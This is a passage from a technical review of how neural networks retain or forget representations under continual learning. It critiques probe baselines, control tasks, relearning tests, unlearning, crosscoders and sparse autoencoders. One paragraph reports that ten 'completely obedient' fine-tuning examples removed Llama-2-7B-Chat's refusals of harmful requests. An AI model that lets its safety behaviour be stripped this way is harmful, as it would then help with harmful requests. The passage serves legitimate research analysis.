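They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, with no protection, and then probed each of its four main layers for the first task:

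| Where the accuracy comes from | Checkpoint | Final network | Final divided by checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on layer 1 | 0.645 | 0.667 | 103% |
| Probe on layer 2 | 0.640 | 0.663 | 104% |
| Probe on layer 3 | 0.605 | 0.603 | 100% |
| Probe on layer 4 | 0.616 | 0.468 | 76% |
| The network's own output | 0.548 | 0.000 | 0% |

The main figure is the 76 per cent for layer 4. Trivedi and Melwani use the term "accessibility gap" for the difference between the final probe score and the network's own accuracy, which is 0.468 here.

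The 103 per cent retention in layer 1, shown in the first row of the table, may mean only that the layer still detects simple patterns, without showing that it ever held much information specific to the first task. Early layers of image classifiers mostly detect patterns such as edges and colours, which are useful for almost any photograph, and a probe can combine these into a fairly good classifier. At the checkpoint, a probe on layer 1 alone already outperformed the whole network.

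The accessibility gap also seems to compare two tests of different difficulty. Guessing among ten classes gives an accuracy of 0.10, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the network was also choosing among the later tasks' classes and always picked one of them. If so, some of the gap comes from giving the probe fewer options, since it was trained only on the first task's classes.

Trivedi and Melwani offer two further pieces of evidence, but neither is independent of the probe. One is a classifier reset, in which they froze the final network and trained a new linear output layer on the first task's data. This reached 0.415, or 75.7 per cent of the original 0.548. But training a linear classifier on frozen activations is what a linear probe does, so it is nearly the same test. The probe scored 0.468 on the activations just before the output layer, so the five-point difference probably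 reflects how the two classifiers were trained. (The study also gives the first task's original accuracy as 0.630 elsewhere. Against that figure, the reset recovered 66 per cent.)

Each saved checkpoint still had its original accuracy after all the later training. This would be true however much the final network had forgotten, because a saved file doesn't change when a different copy of the network trains.

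Trivedi and Melwani's geometric measurements suggest that the final probe may rely mostly on new features, learned from later tasks, that happen to separate the old classes. The main directions of variation in the final activations were at an average angle of 79 degrees to those in the checkpoint, which is close to perpendicular. They take this as a sign that the old information survives spread thinly over many directions, and report that the checkpoint's top 300 directions contained 58 per cent of the final activations' squared length. But in the 512-dimensional last layer of a standard ResNet-18, 300 random directions would contain 59 per cent on average. The top 100 directions contained 33 per cent, against 20 per cent for random ones, so some of the overlap exceeds chance. Leaving the first task out of training, as Hess, Verwimp and colleagues did, would test whether the probe relies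 on new features.

### Subtracting a baseline

The study gives no probe score for an untrained network, and it reports no repeated runs or error bars. The missing baseline matters because the probe score would not have started from zero. A better measure of retention subtracts it from both scores:

$$\text{corrected retention} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{baseline}}{\text{checkpoint} - \text{baseline}}$$

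If the baseline is the network from just before the task, this is 1 minus the relative forgetting of Hess and colleagues. For the first task, that network is the untrained one. Since nobody has published its score for this experiment, the baselines below are invented, apart from 0.10, which is the score for guessing:

| Baseline | Corrected retention in layer 4 |
|---|---|
| 0.00 (no correction) | 76% |
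| 0.10 | 71% |
| 0.20 | 64% |
| 0.30 | 53% |
| 0.40 | 31% |

With a baseline of 0.40, the calculation is 0.068 divided by 0.216, or about 0.31. Depending on the baseline, the same two probe scores could therefore mean that the model kept most of what the task added or lost most of it.

The corrected figure is sensitive to small errors when the baseline is high, because the denominator is then small. With a baseline of 0.40, an error of 0.02 in the final score changes the result by 9 percentage points. The corrected figure therefore needs several training runs and an error bar, and it is unreliable for a layer that the task barely improved. It can also exceed 100 per cent when later tasks improve the features.

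If researchers compare the network only with an untrained or pre-task baseline, features it relearned from later tasks still count as retained. To exclude these, they can measure its lead in probe accuracy over a network that skipped the task, and divide the lead at the end of training by the lead just after the task. In the results of Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, this ratio is 0.4 per cent for the first task, about 8 per cent for the sixth and less than 20 per cent for each of the first nine. This control requires training another network for each task tested, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

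### What the probe learns by itself

The probe is also a trained classifier, and a powerful one can learn a task that the network never represented in any convenient form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this using English parts of speech. In the real task, the probe reads a language model's activations for a word and predicts one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. In the control task, the researcher gives every word a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition, and trains the same kind of probe again. Because grammar doesn't help predict the random tags, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

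Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with almost the same real accuracy could differ greatly in selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

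Training the probes on fewer sentences made them more selective for parts of speech without reducing their accuracy much. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity.

A retention figure is a comparison between two representations, and accounting for selectivity can also change how they compare. In the same language model, a linear probe scored 0.6 points lower on the second layer than on the first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. The probe may have scored slightly higher on the first layer because it could identify each word more easily there. Selectivity could similarly change between the checkpoint and the final network while the probe score stays level, so the researcher should run the control on both.

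*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks in this form because random tags make the task unnatural. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has one tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that did well by other tests scored 74.48 per cent on random tags and looked the least selective of those compared. The paper questions the control's assumption that a probe learns random tags without help from the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids tuning the probe for selectivity by measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which also penalises complicated probes.

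Image tasks need a different control because the same image does not appear in both training and test data. If every image had its own random label, any probe would score at chance on new images. The researcher could instead divide the old task's ten classes into two groups, once at random and once meaningfully, such as into animals and vehicles, and train the probe to predict the group in each case. If the probe does equally well on both divisions, it is probably identifying each image's class and mapping that class to its group.

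The best control removes any other cue the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a language model's written reasoning would help the model answer directly. Early activations helped more often than late ones, and a probe could have scored well just by detecting position, so the researchers shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat this control.

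The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. High selectivity doesn't show that the network retained the property from task A, because a probe might have read it just as well before the network learned that task. Testing retention therefore still requires a pre-task baseline, which selectivity can supplement.

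The kind of probe can even decide which continual learning method looks best. Sun, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Representational Continuity with Supervised Continued Pretraining*, trained networks on sequences of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tasks, then gave each test a tenth of the old data:

| Test on old tasks | Plain training | Synaptic intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, network frozen | 77.64% | 85.87% |
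| Linear probe, network frozen | 88.30% | 90.91% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 93.46% | 91.05% |

Synaptic intelligence was 8 points ahead on the simplest test and 2 points behind on the most flexible one. Both rankings are valid because the tests measure different things. Protection kept the old classes easier to read from the existing activations, but it left the network slightly worse at relearning them.

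### Relearning

Fine-tuning can reveal information that a linear probe can't read, but it can also teach the network the task again. A relearning test is therefore informative only if the researcher knows how quickly a network without the old knowledge would have learned the task.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment that largely solves this problem. They invented people with random attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a language model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on answering questions about the same people (Task 0), and then on 20,000 new people (Task 1). Within 150 training steps of Task 1, the model's accuracy on the Task 0 questions fell from nearly 100 to about 10 per cent.

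To test whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers fine-tuned it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. After the first 150 steps, the recovered accuracy was still nearly 100 per cent, and it was 96 per cent at the end of Task 1. The researchers call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model had kept the knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply it to the task.

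This is strong evidence that the facts survived. But the model had learned them from the statements before Task 0, which was designed to teach it only how to answer questions about them. The model therefore kept this earlier knowledge, and most of what it lost was what Task 0 had added. The result does not conflict with the finding of Hess, Verwimp and colleagues that networks lose most of what each task adds.

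A second experiment by Zheng, Cai and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model that refuses harmful requests, on ten examples that told it to be completely obedient. Its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 100 per cent to zero. Training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99 per cent. But refusal is a general behaviour, and ten examples might teach it to a model that had never refused before. The experiment lacked a control in which a model without safety training receives the same ten refusals.

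*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes spurious forgetting to alignment that covers only the first few tokens (pieces of text) of an answer. This would fit the Mistral model described earlier, which began its answers to sums with a code letter. A relearning test on held-out sums could help show whether the model had lost its arithmetic or only the right way to begin an answer.

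If forgetting is spurious, protecting every important weight may be unnecessary. In the invented-people experiment, freezing only the bottom layers raised final accuracy on the old task from 11 to 44 per cent, while the other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22. Almost all the facts were recoverable, so even with the bottom layers frozen, the model gave wrong answers for more than half of the facts it apparently retained.

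### Unlearning, the reverse case

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a network. Its aim is the opposite of continual learning's, but both raise the question of whether a network's outputs reflect the information it retains internally. A natural baseline for unlearning is a network trained from scratch without the chosen data, which serves the same purpose as the network that skipped one task in continual learning.

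Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, applied several unlearning methods to a ResNet-18 to remove one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on all ten classes. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the networks on five images from the removed class and counted the passes, or epochs, until accuracy on that class reached 90 per cent. The two retention columns below are calculated from their probe scores:

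| Network | Own accuracy on the class | Probe accuracy | Divided by original | Corrected retention | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.20% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Retrained without the class | 0.00% | 45.14% | 46% | 0% | 44–48 (7 of 10 runs) |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 46.02% | 47% | 2% | 4–5 (3 of 3) |
| SSD | 0.00% | 70.24% | 72% | 47% | 25–35 (3 of 3) |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.24% | 72% | 47% | 15–16 (2 of 3) |
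| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 74.68% | 76% | 56% | Not reached (0 of 3) |
| POUR-P | 0.00% | 83.38% | 85% | 72% | – |

A probe identified the class 45 per cent of the time in the retrained network, which had been trained without any labelled examples of it. Features learned from the other nine classes and from earlier training on CIFAR-100 were enough for this. Without a correction, the network would appear to have retained 46 per cent of a class it had never learned. The correction lowers the Amnesiac method's figure from 76 to 56 per cent. The uncorrected figure happens to be the same as that for layer 4 in Trivedi and Melwani's study.

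The main finding holds after the correction. Four of the methods reduced the network's own accuracy on the class to practically zero, but linear probes could still identify the class far more accurately than in the retrained network. The network's activations had therefore kept a good deal of information about the class.

The relearning results agree with the probe for SSD and POUR-D, which recovered the class sooner than the retrained networks did. They disagree for the other two methods tested. Amnesiac had a high probe score but did not relearn the class within the time allowed. SCRUB's probe score was almost the same as that of the retrained networks, but it relearned the class within five epochs. By then its accuracy on the other nine classes was zero, so it may have been giving every image the same label. Neither test can therefore replace the other, and relearning speed needs to be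 reported with accuracy on the other classes.

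## Following individual features through training

A linear probe can score as well on the final network as on the checkpoint while relying on different features in each. Researchers have to identify features at the checkpoint and follow each one through later training to find out whether the network kept them. Masip and colleagues measure how the vector that encodes each feature moves. Filus and colleagues instead test whether a dictionary of features learned at the checkpoint still fits the later network.

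### Rotation, fading and allocated capacity

The vector $\phi_i$ gives the direction in which a layer encodes feature $i$, and its length gives the strength of the encoding. Later training can rotate this vector or change its length. Masip and colleagues call a decrease in length "fading".

Both changes matter because features overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others. Allocated capacity measures how exclusively a feature holds its direction:

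$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^\top\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i^\top\phi_j)^2}$$

The sum covers every feature in the layer, including feature $i$ itself. If two features have vectors of length 1 at 90 degrees to each other, their dot product is 0 and each has a capacity of $1/(1+0) = 1$. At 60 degrees the dot product is 0.5, and each has a capacity of $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$. If the first vector then fades to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94. At 90 degrees, both capacities would stay at 1 until the first vector vanished.

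A feature can also keep its full capacity and still become useless to the network. Later layers read feature $i$ through a readout vector $r_i$, whose dot product with the layer's activation estimates how strongly the feature is present. If $\phi_i$ rotates by 60 degrees and $r_i$ stays fixed, the readout picks up only half of the signal, even with no other feature nearby. This is readout misalignment, and a new readout aligned with the new direction would repair it.

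Later layers can repair some losses of capacity, although Masip and colleagues argue that they cannot. If the two vectors at 60 degrees are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the readout (1, −0.58) gives 1 for the first feature and about 0 for the second, so a later layer could still separate them. When a layer has more features than dimensions, as in superposition, such readouts cannot exist for every feature at once. Low capacity therefore means that interference is likely, but researchers still need a trained readout to establish that information has been lost.

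### What makes a feature move

The toy model from the section on meaningful structure, in which the output is a weighted sum of features, also predicts how training on task B moves a feature. For squared error, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the vector on average by

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\left(\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\right) w$$

$\beta_i$, $\gamma_j$ and $w$ are defined as before, but for task B. $\beta_i$ measures how well feature $i$ predicts the label, $\gamma_j$ measures how heavily the output relies on feature $j$, and $w$ is the readout vector. $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the average product of the activations of features $i$ and $j$ on task B's data.

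If task B never activates feature $i$, everything inside the brackets is zero and the vector doesn't change, although weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, could still shrink it. If task B activates the feature but its labels are unrelated to the feature, $\beta_i$ is zero, and training changes the vector until the new output no longer depends on the feature. For example, if only feature $i$ is active, with $\Sigma_{ii} = 1$, $\gamma_i = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the vector moves by $-0.05\,w$, regardless of its role in task A.

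Masip and colleagues tested these predictions on a network that had to pack 80 known features into 20 dimensions. It learned five tasks in turn, each of which required five numerical outputs. Each task had 100,000 examples, and each feature was absent from 90 per cent of them. When tasks used separate features, there was almost no forgetting. When all tasks activated the same features, forgetting depended on whether the features played the same role in each task. The scores below run from 0 for no loss to 1 for a complete loss, averaged over five random seeds:

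| Role of the shared features in different tasks | Loss with the original readout | Loss with a newly trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | – |
| The same | 0.21 | Near 0 |

The bottom row is odd at first sight, since nothing about the features' role had changed. But later tasks had strengthened the shared features, and their vectors had grown by about 44 per cent. The old readout, calibrated to the shorter vectors, now returned numbers that were too large. A correct answer of 6 would become about 8.6. CKA hardly registered the change, because the directions were stable. (A classifier that picks its largest output would suffer less from uniform growth.)

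In the top row, the vectors had also grown by about 44 per cent, but a new probe lost 0.16. Masip and colleagues suggest that conflicting tasks disrupted an arrangement of the features that had kept interference between them low.

Adding layers without nonlinearities worsened forgetting, even though it did not change the range of functions the network could compute. When tasks shared features that were relevant to only one of them, deeper networks lost nearly all of the old features' capacity. Even when each task had separate features, deeper networks forgot somewhat, apparently because the feature vectors grew and the old readouts no longer matched them.

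Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, asked whether overlap by itself makes a feature vulnerable. They generated inputs from known features with a fixed random network and trained a second network on a sequence of tasks with replay. To locate a feature, they fed in an input containing only that feature and recorded the resulting activation, whose length is the feature's strength, $R$. They measured overlap, $S$, by summing the squared lengths of the other features' projections onto that feature's direction.

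They then fitted an equation that uses $R$, $S$ and the time since the feature first appeared in training to predict how fast $R$ rises or falls. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped lost strength fastest. For strong features, overlap made little difference and sometimes went with a slight gain in strength.

This agrees with the capacity formula, which in these terms is $C = R^2/(R^2 + S)$. A feature with $S = 0.25$ has a capacity of 0.8 at a strength of 1 and 0.5 at a strength of 0.5, as in the example above. So the features that faded fastest started with the least capacity. However, the equation came from a flexible fit to a toy model, and it treats forgetting as a loss of strength. The growing vectors in the experiment by Masip and colleagues would therefore count as perfectly retained, despite the errors they caused.

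### Crosscoders

Real networks don't come with a list of their features. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that finds candidate features in several networks at once, such as copies of one network saved after each task. For each input $x$, it computes one shared list of feature activations and uses them to reconstruct every copy's activations:

$$\hat{a}^{(t)}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i^{(t)} + b^{(t)}$$

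All copies share the activation $f_i(x)$, but each copy $t$ has its own vector $\phi_i^{(t)}$ and constant offset $b^{(t)}$. Comparing the vectors across copies shows whether the feature rotated or faded.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They point out that it counts a feature as the same if it activates on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of two versions of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Each version had between four and five thousand features that the other lacked. Almost all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both versions, but a few thousand had very low or negative similarity. The researchers suspect the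 fine-tuned model used those concepts in a new way. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* applied crosscoders to snapshots from pre-training, so the method also suits longer sequences of copies.

### A vision transformer on five tasks

Masip and colleagues applied this method to a small vision transformer, an image classifier that splits a picture into patches and relates them through attention. It had six layers with 128 dimensions each. They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes: dogs and trucks, cats and cars, horses and birds, frogs and deer, and aeroplanes and ships. The network trained on each task for 100 passes through that task's data, using fine-tuning without protection, and had a separate output head for each task. The researchers repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

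After the last task, they trained a crosscoder on all five saved copies, using images from every task. It had 192 candidate features, and at most six could be active at a time. For each task they selected the five most important features, scoring importance as $\beta_i\gamma_i$. A feature scores highly only if it predicts the label and the output relies on it. They then followed these features through the later copies.

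The researchers also computed capacity after rescaling every vector to length 1, to separate fading from overlap. In the last layer, this normalised capacity stayed largely stable while accuracy on old tasks fell. The vectors of important features grew while the network learned their task and mostly shrank afterwards. Fading therefore looked like a better explanation than overlap. Weight decay can't have caused the fading, because the researchers had set it to zero.

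Masip and colleagues also tested whether misalignment could explain the drop in accuracy. For each old task, they built a new output head by adding up the final feature vectors, weighted by their original importance. If the features had merely moved, this head should have restored the old accuracy. It restored accuracy only for dogs and trucks, which share useful features with cats and cars, and helped only slightly on the others. They concluded that fading was the main cause.

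The rebuilt head weakens that conclusion because it reads each feature along the feature's own vector. When features overlap, this is often not the best direction, as the example with the readout (1, −0.58) shows. A head trained from scratch on old images might have recovered more.

When the network had a single head for all ten classes, feature lengths fell less sharply and normalised capacity fell more than in the original setting, so overlap seemed to matter more. In the original setting, features in two earlier layers gained capacity during training. This fits the probe scores in Trivedi and Melwani's experiment, which rose slightly in the first two layers while the last layer lost information.

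The images that most activated the important features suggest that several of these features responded to backgrounds. The most important feature for dogs and trucks seemed to track background areas, and others seemed to track asphalt or grass. Following the features that a task relied on can therefore mean following responses to the backgrounds in its images. The next section discusses how far such interpretations can be trusted.

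### Fading in the network or in the crosscoder

A crosscoder's own training can distort the lengths it reports. Studies that compare two models often classify features by relative length, for which *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives the formula

$$R_i = \frac{\|\phi_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\|\phi_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|\phi_i^{\text{tuned}}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, and a value near 1 indicates a feature found only in the base model. With the checkpoint as the base model and the final network as the tuned one, a feature that shrinks from length 2 to length 1 scores 0.67.

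In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the standard training penalty can make shared features look exclusive to one model. The penalty grows with the length of each vector. If a feature contributes only a little to one model, the crosscoder may reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature's vector for that model to zero, even though the feature is still present. The crosscoder may also rebuild the feature in one of the models from a different combination of entries.

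To detect this, Minder and colleagues took the feature's vector from the model in which it appeared and found the multiple that best fitted the other model's activations. A multiple near zero suggests that the feature really is absent from the other model. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, a standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat-tuned version, and most of them failed this check. A crosscoder that limits how many features can be active, with no penalty on length, largely avoided the problem.

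The crosscoder in the vision transformer experiment limited the number of active features and applied a small penalty on vector length. The crosscoder could therefore have caused some of the fading, although the penalty can't explain all of it, since vectors in earlier layers grew under the same settings. The check by Minder and colleagues would be easy to add, but it uses the old direction, so it could miss a feature that had rotated as well as shrunk.

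*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a bias in the other direction, in which standard crosscoders favour shared features because each entry must help to reconstruct both models. In continual learning, this could make an old feature seem to persist after it has gone.

### Sorting features by what became of them

Filus and colleagues keep the dictionary fixed. They studied ResNet-18 image classifiers trained with plain fine-tuning, EWC, Learning without Forgetting (LwF) or DER++, which combines replay with distillation. For each old task, the procedure had five steps:

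1. Train an SAE on the checkpoint's activations for the old task's images. Its candidate features, which the researchers call concepts, numbered twice the layer's dimensions.
2. List the active concepts. A concept is "on" for an image if its activation exceeds its average over the training images, and it counts as active if it is on for at least 5 per cent of them.
3. Pass the old task's images through the later network and encode the new activations with the same SAE. See which concepts are still active.
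4. Fit a linear translation, $T(h) = Wh + b$, that turns the later network's activations back into the checkpoint's as closely as possible. Encode the translated activations of test images and look again.
5. For the concepts that disappeared in step 3, train a classifier on the later network's untranslated activations to predict which images had activated each one at the checkpoint.

The translation undoes any change that amounts to a reversible linear map. If training merely reordered a layer's units, the SAE's reading would be scrambled in step 3 and perfectly restored in step 4. The same holds if every activation rotates or shrinks by a constant factor. A concept can therefore have one of these outcomes:

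| Outcome | Active in the later network | Active after translation | Predictable by a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | Yes | – | – |
| Seemingly deleted | No | Depends on the next tests | Depends on the next tests |
| Recovered | No | Yes | – |
| Decodable | No | No | Yes (F1 above 0) |
| Lost | No | No | No (F1 of 0) |

"Seemingly deleted" is a provisional label for concepts that are eventually classed as recovered, decodable or lost. The F1 score combines the share of the classifier's chosen images that activated the concept with the share of all activating images that the classifier finds.

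Translation restored many of the seemingly deleted concepts, and none met the definition of lost. Overall, a three-layer nonlinear translator did no better than the linear one. The researchers conclude that much apparent forgetting is roughly linear change in the representation, which leaves information present but harder for the network to use. They also found signs of real damage, because a classifier trained on the checkpoint's activations fully regained its accuracy on translated activations only under LwF.

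### High forgetting with readable concepts

The most striking result is that a method's accuracy on the old task did not predict how readable the old concepts remained. The accuracies below come from CIFAR-10 split into two tasks of five classes. The last two columns compare the methods with each other:

| Method | Old task, before | Old task, after | Points lost | New task | Seemingly deleted concepts | Readability of those concepts |
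|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 93.30% | 66.94% | 26.36 | 96.36% | More | Lower |
| EWC | 72.34% | 46.08% | 26.26 | 88.96% | More | Higher |
| DER++ | 93.42% | 85.58% | 7.84 | 96.48% | Fewer | Lower |
| LwF | 91.36% | 90.82% | 0.54 | 95.32% | Fewer | Higher |

EWC forgot far more than DER++, but the concepts it seemed to have deleted remained easier to decode. Filus and colleagues take this to mean that DER++ better preserves a network's outputs, while EWC and LwF better preserve its internal organisation. If that is right, weight protection could keep an old task's features intact even as the network loses the ability to use them to answer.

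The EWC row gives reason for caution, because EWC scored only 72.34 per cent on the first task, 21 points below plain fine-tuning. EWC's penalty ties weights to an earlier checkpoint, and there is none during the first task, so the two methods should have trained in the same way on that task and reached about the same accuracy.

Different training settings are the most likely explanation. The appendix by Filus and colleagues lists settings for the SAE, the translation and the classifiers, but for the networks they relied on Mammoth, a software library for continual learning. The library's documentation, AImageLab's *Define and handle the model arguments*, describes a "best" option that loads the number of training passes, the learning rate and other settings for the chosen method. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020), which introduced DER++, also used settings chosen separately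 for each method. This is a sensible way to measure how well each method can perform, but it means the networks may have differed before any protection began.

The comparison between EWC and DER++ involves two different sets of concepts, because each network had its own SAE, trained on its own checkpoint. A network that is right 72 per cent of the time may rely on simpler patterns, such as overall colour, than one that is right 93 per cent. Simple patterns are probably easier to decode from any later network, whether or not EWC protected them.

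Selection may widen the gap further, since the last column covers only concepts that disappeared. Suppose one method loses 10 of its 100 concepts, with an average F1 of 0.5, and another loses 50, with an average of 0.7. If the surviving concepts all score 0.9, the averages over all 100 are 0.86 for the first method and 0.80 for the second, which reverses the order. DER++ had fewer deletions than EWC, so its remaining cases may simply have been the most badly damaged. (LwF combined few deletions with high readability, so selection doesn't always work against the method that deletes less.)

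A longer experiment offers somewhat better evidence that the most accurate method is not always the best at keeping old concepts readable. It used ten tasks of 20 classes each from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. DER++ had the best overall accuracy, but its old concepts became steadily harder to decode as tasks accumulated. LwF was less accurate, but its concepts stayed almost equally decodable throughout. Here too, LwF's lower accuracy on each task may mean it had learned simpler concepts.

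Researchers could test this directly by training one network on the first task and then continuing from that checkpoint with each method. Every method would start with the same weights, SAE and list of concepts. They could then score every concept on the list, including those that stayed active.

### What "recovered" and "lost" require

No concept was lost in these experiments, but the definition of loss makes losing one almost impossible. A concept counts as lost only if its classifier has an F1 score of zero, which means the classifier did not correctly identify any image that activates the concept. If 5 per cent of images activate a concept, a classifier that tosses a coin for each image would have an F1 of about 0.09, so the concept would count as decodable. With 50 such images in the test, the chance of missing them all is less than one in a quadrillion.

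Balanced accuracy has a clearer baseline. It averages the classifier's accuracy on images that activated the concept and its accuracy on those that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Filus and colleagues also report this measure. Under plain fine-tuning, two of their examples of decodable concepts had F1 scores of 0.44 and 0.28, but their balanced accuracies were 0.88 and 0.75, clearly above chance. A useful definition of a "lost" concept would be one whose score does not exceed that of a null model.

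The study's null model shuffles the descriptions of images to check that the images activating a concept resemble each other more than random ones do. This supports the claim that the concepts are coherent, but it doesn't test whether they are retained. The study doesn't use the obvious null models from the previous section, an untrained network and a network that skipped the old task.

The gap matters most for the translation, a linear map from the later network's activations to the checkpoint's. Researchers fit it on images from the old task, so it can use anything in the later network that correlates with the old concepts. Testing it on new images rules out memorisation, but it could still rely on generic features. If the checkpoint had a concept for red vehicles, a network that had never seen the old task might represent redness and wheels well enough for a linear map to reconstruct that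 concept. Fitting the same translation from a network that skipped the old task would show how many concepts it can reconstruct without that training.

A successful translation also shows only what a linear map could extract. The deployed network has no such map and would need old examples to learn one.

### When the network builds a replacement

Suppose the checkpoint recognises cats by their pointed ears. Later training erases that feature, and the network then learns a new one, in another direction, that responds to whiskers. A fixed SAE has no entry for whiskers, so it would show the ear feature disappearing but miss its replacement. After translation, the ear feature might instead count as recovered, because ears and whiskers mostly appear in the same pictures and the linear map could use the whisker feature to reconstruct it.

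A crosscoder can list the whisker feature, because it trains on the later network's activations as well. If ears and whiskers activate on sufficiently different images, it should give them separate entries, one fading and one growing. If they activate on nearly the same images, the crosscoder will probably merge them into one feature that seems to have changed direction:

| Method | The old feature rotates | A new feature responds to the same images |
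|---|---|---|
| Fixed SAE | Seems deleted | Seems deleted |
| Fixed SAE with linear translation | Recovered, if the change is roughly linear | May seem recovered |
| Crosscoder | Same feature, new direction | May seem to be the same feature |

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose an intermediate approach. They take an SAE trained before fine-tuning and train it further so that its entries can adapt to the changed model.

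Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are preferable when fine-tuning makes up a larger share of a model's total training, while a fixed SAE shows how a model uses its existing features in new contexts. By that reasoning, a fixed SAE suits a large pre-trained model that receives a light update, and a crosscoder better suits a small network that learns ten equally long tasks from scratch.

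None of these methods can show whether a feature survived or the network rebuilt it if they compare only two copies of the network. Copies saved at short intervals would help. If a feature's vector shrinks to almost nothing early in task B and later grows back in a new direction, the network has probably rebuilt the feature. If the vector keeps its length and turns gradually, the feature has more likely survived. Masip and colleagues suggest tracking their measures around the switch between tasks, during the temporary drop in performance known as the stability gap.

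## Whether the extracted features are meaningful

A feature can survive later training unchanged and still be arbitrary. An SAE learns whatever features help it reconstruct activations sparsely, so it produces candidate features from any network, and some will look meaningful to a person. Researchers who report that a network kept its "penguin feature" have to show that the label is right and that the same procedure would not have found an equally readable feature in a network that learned nothing.

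### How features get their labels

The simplest way to check whether a feature is meaningful is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Filus and colleagues did this with the top nine images for selected features of their image classifiers. Some sets were easy to name, such as penguins or brown, furry objects. Others were mixed, with backpacks and towers in one set and cats and cars in another. The researchers call these lower-quality features but still point to the recurring objects as motifs. That standard is easy to meet. The cats and cars came from a task with five classes, so any nine images must include at least two of the same class.

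The top images also show only one end of a feature's range. A feature that responds most to penguins might respond half as strongly to hundreds of unrelated pictures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs with random ones on CLIP, an image model. For each feature, they showed the image that activated it most and images from the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of activation. Some trained features showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many were ambiguous.

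SAEs for language models have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually ask another language model to write the labels and then test whether each label predicts when its feature activates. Korznikov and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 text sequences that activate the feature most.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to describe what they have in common.
3. Assemble a test set of 50 sequences that activate the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that don't.
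4. Give a separate GPT-4o-mini only the description, and ask it which sequences activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives. In "simulation", the model predicts how strongly each token activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In "fuzzing", the model is given text with certain tokens marked and judges whether they are the ones that activated the feature.

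A balanced test set can make a poor label look good. Suppose a feature activates on one sequence in 1,000, and its label fits 90 per cent of those sequences and 10 per cent of the rest. The label scores 0.90 on the balanced test, but in ordinary text the feature would activate on fewer than one in 100 of the sequences the label fits. Random negatives also let overly broad labels pass. One feature in Heap and colleagues' examples received a label about economic concepts, growth and business, although its top three examples all centred on the word "Development". Random text is mostly not about economics, so the test would rarely expose this error unless it included economic text without that word.

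Monosemanticity scores avoid labels altogether. They measure how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to each other:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j}$$

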